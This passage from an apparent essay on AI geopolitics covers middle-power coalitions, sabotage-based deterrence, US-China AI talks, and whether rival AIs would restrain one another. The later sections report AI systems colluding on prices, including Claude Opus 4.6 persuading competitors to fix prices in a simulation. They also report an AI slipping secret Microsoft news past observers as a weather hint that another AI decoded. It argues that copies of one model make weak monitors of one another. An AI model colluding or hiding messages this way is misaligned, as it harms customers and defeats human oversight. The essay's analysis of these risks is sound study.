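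*AGI and World Government* suggests what such a promise might look like for states. It favours a coalition of democracies that jointly develops the most advanced AI under an arrangement that expires after a set number of years. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, because with one vote per person, a member could take control by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. Countries outside the coalition would get large benefits and assurances about their sovereignty. Those assurances would need to be credible, but outsiders would find it hard to believe a coalition that was about to become far stronger than they were.

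### What middle powers can bargain with

Countries other than the United States and China have good reason to want a coalition, and some of them have a lot to offer. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, discussed their options in a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. These middle powers make equipment and memory that the chip industry needs, and they have factories where AI systems could test designs and learn from the results. They can also build data centres, which American developers badly want.

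Leicht proposes that countries offer data centres in exchange for access to AI models. A country that could build about a gigawatt of capacity in one to two years would ask for the same models the developer sells to American customers. He prefers deals with companies to deals with the US government. A technology agreement between Britain and the United States went badly after American negotiators brought food safety standards into the talks. A company with expensive data centres abroad would also lobby the US government to let it keep its promises.

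He also wants governments to screen foreign investment. The owner of a robotics factory might sell it to an American investor for several times what it seems to be worth, without realising how much more it would be worth once AI could run it. A leader could gain control of a chokepoint this way without threatening anyone.

Such deals would give middle powers a stake in the leader's success but wouldn't stop it from widening its lead. Leicht thinks they would need a frontier model of their own to do that. He estimates the cost at about $500 billion over four years. That averages $125 billion a year, less than Meta alone expects to invest in 2026. His ideal coalition consists of the European Union, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea, which could afford it together.

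The project would need around three million advanced chips and, at the start, American coding agents to help its engineers. Washington could withhold both, which is a bigger obstacle than money. It could also impose tariffs or stop sharing intelligence, which would be especially serious for Europe because of the war in Ukraine. The coalition could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment in return, but only if its members stayed united.

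Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan and South Korea would risk their fairly good relations with the United States by joining a European-led project that might fail. Without Japan and South Korea, the coalition would lack some of its best bargaining assets. He also thinks waiting six months would add at least $100 billion to the project's cost, and governments could easily take longer to approve the first $500 billion.

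He sees one opening, which is that officials in Washington might assume the project would fail like earlier European attempts to catch up, and let it buy chips until it was too late to stop it. It would be odd to base a $500 billion plan on that mistake, but a leader could plausibly underestimate its rivals.

### Sabotage and preventive attack

States that can't keep up with a leader might try to damage it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, propose using this threat as a deterrent. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War idea that neither superpower would launch a nuclear attack because the other would destroy it in return.

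Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that if a state tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. The rivals might start by spying on it, then interfere with training or hack the power supply, and bomb the data centres only if everything else failed. Each state would expect this and so wouldn't try. Hendrycks and his colleagues think the major powers are already roughly in this position. They propose making it more stable by building data centres far from cities and making clear in advance which actions would lead to which responses.

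Whether a threat is believable depends on how much harm a country would suffer by carrying it out. Suppose domination by a rival would do a country 100 units of harm, and bombing the rival's data centres would work half the time but bring 30 units of harm in retaliation. The country should attack only if it thinks the rival otherwise has more than a 60 percent chance of dominating. A cyberattack that would work one time in five but bring only 5 units of harm would be worthwhile at any chance above 25 percent. Quiet sabotage is therefore much more likely than bombing, though less likely to stop the rival.

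Critics doubt that the Cold War comparison holds. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney point out that a nuclear attack is obvious, whereas nobody can say exactly when AI research becomes a bid for domination. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that spies might miss the most important progress, because they can count chips and power lines but can't see a better algorithm in satellite images. Hendrycks has replied that deterrence is still better than the alternatives.

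A successful attack might also achieve little. After Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq started a larger and more secret programme to build a nuclear weapon. Bombing a data centre would destroy chips that take months or years to replace, but the researchers could continue elsewhere with copies of their models. Rivals might have to attack repeatedly to hold a determined leader back, and a nuclear power might not tolerate that for long.

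The threat of sabotage could still lead to war by mistake. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* argues that if people believe someone is about to take over the world with AI, they have a reason to strike first, even if such an AI is impossible. *AGI and World Government* likewise predicts that the prospect of a world government would make excluded countries more likely to steal models, cut corners on safety or launch attacks.

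### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China, the two countries most likely to lead, have begun to talk about AI but have agreed on little so far. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). Reports of the Washington summit that month differ slightly. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the leaders agreed to create the channel. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that they agreed only to continue the dialogue and discuss a way to notify each other of incidents.

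Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI. Just before the meeting, the United States had tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China. The day after the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how this would work.

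A working channel between the American and Chinese governments could prevent some false alarms. If an American AI system broke into a Chinese power company by accident, for example, American officials could explain before China treated it as sabotage. But neither government has announced limits on its computing power or inspections of its data centres, and nothing they have made public would stop one country from outgrowing the other.

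### Whether rival AIs would check one another

If governments failed, other AI systems might still restrain a leading one. Foresight Institute compares this to the US Constitution, which sets institutions against one another so that none can take over. An AI that is one small player among many has a reason to defend rules that protect it from the others. The competing AIs Thompson describes protect people in a similar way, but only if they don't agree to take everything.

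Markets are a good place to test whether AIs would reach such agreements. Sellers earn more if they all keep prices high, but each is tempted to undercut the others. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and three other economists had two simple programs set prices for competing products over many rounds and learn by trial and error what earned the most. The programs could see each other's past prices but couldn't exchange messages, and nobody told them to cooperate.

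Each product cost 1 to make. Ordinary competition would have led to a price of about 1.47, and a monopolist would have charged about 1.92. With two programs, profits ended up about 85 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Collusion weakened but persisted with more sellers, as that figure fell to 64 percent with three and 56 percent with four. When the economists made one of the two programs cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then gradually raised their prices again.

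Those programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, but language models need far fewer. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer gave GPT-4 control of two competing firms' prices for 300 rounds. Each copy could see past prices and leave notes for itself, but couldn't talk to the other. Prices settled above the competitive level, although the instructions didn't mention collusion. Adding a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales led to lower prices, but they were still above the competitive level.

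AIs that can talk to each other may make a deal. In a simulation of competing vending-machine businesses that the company Andon Labs ran in early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was told to make as much money as possible, and it persuaded its three competitors to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water.

Evidence from real markets offers some support. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted the software. The researchers had to infer which stations used it from changes in how they set prices, so this evidence is less direct than the experiments.

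People might not notice a deal between AIs even if they could read every message. Foresight Institute describes an experiment in which researchers gave an AI secret bad news about Microsoft and told it not to reveal the news, but allowed it to discuss the weather. When someone asked about investing in the company, the AI mentioned clouds on the horizon. A second AI understood the hint and advised accordingly.

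This evidence shows that AIs can cooperate against customers without being told to, but it is much weaker evidence that they would cooperate against their owners. In the pricing experiments, colluding helped the AIs do the job they had been given, and charging a high price for water is very different from plotting to seize power. The experiments also involved only a few AIs in simple, repeated situations with a clear measure of success.

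A cartel can punish cheats if its members deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose two sellers each earn 5 a round at the high price. If one undercuts the other in the first round, it earns 9, but the price war that follows leaves each with 2 a round. Over four rounds, the cheat earns 15 instead of the 20 it would have earned by keeping the deal. If there were only one round, it would earn 9 by cheating instead of 5. A takeover is closer to a single round, since an AI that helped another to win might be unable to make the winner share the proceeds afterwards.

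People could give AIs more reason to betray one another. Competition authorities often excuse the first cartel member to confess, and developers could similarly offer computing time, or a promise not to delete it, to an AI that exposed a plot. The AI would have to believe the offer, a problem Salib and Goldstein wanted to solve with contracts. The offer would probably work worst with copies of a single model, because they may already want the same thing and have no deal to betray. A government that used one developer's AI to monitor other copies of it would therefore be relying on the AIs with the least reason to expose a plot.
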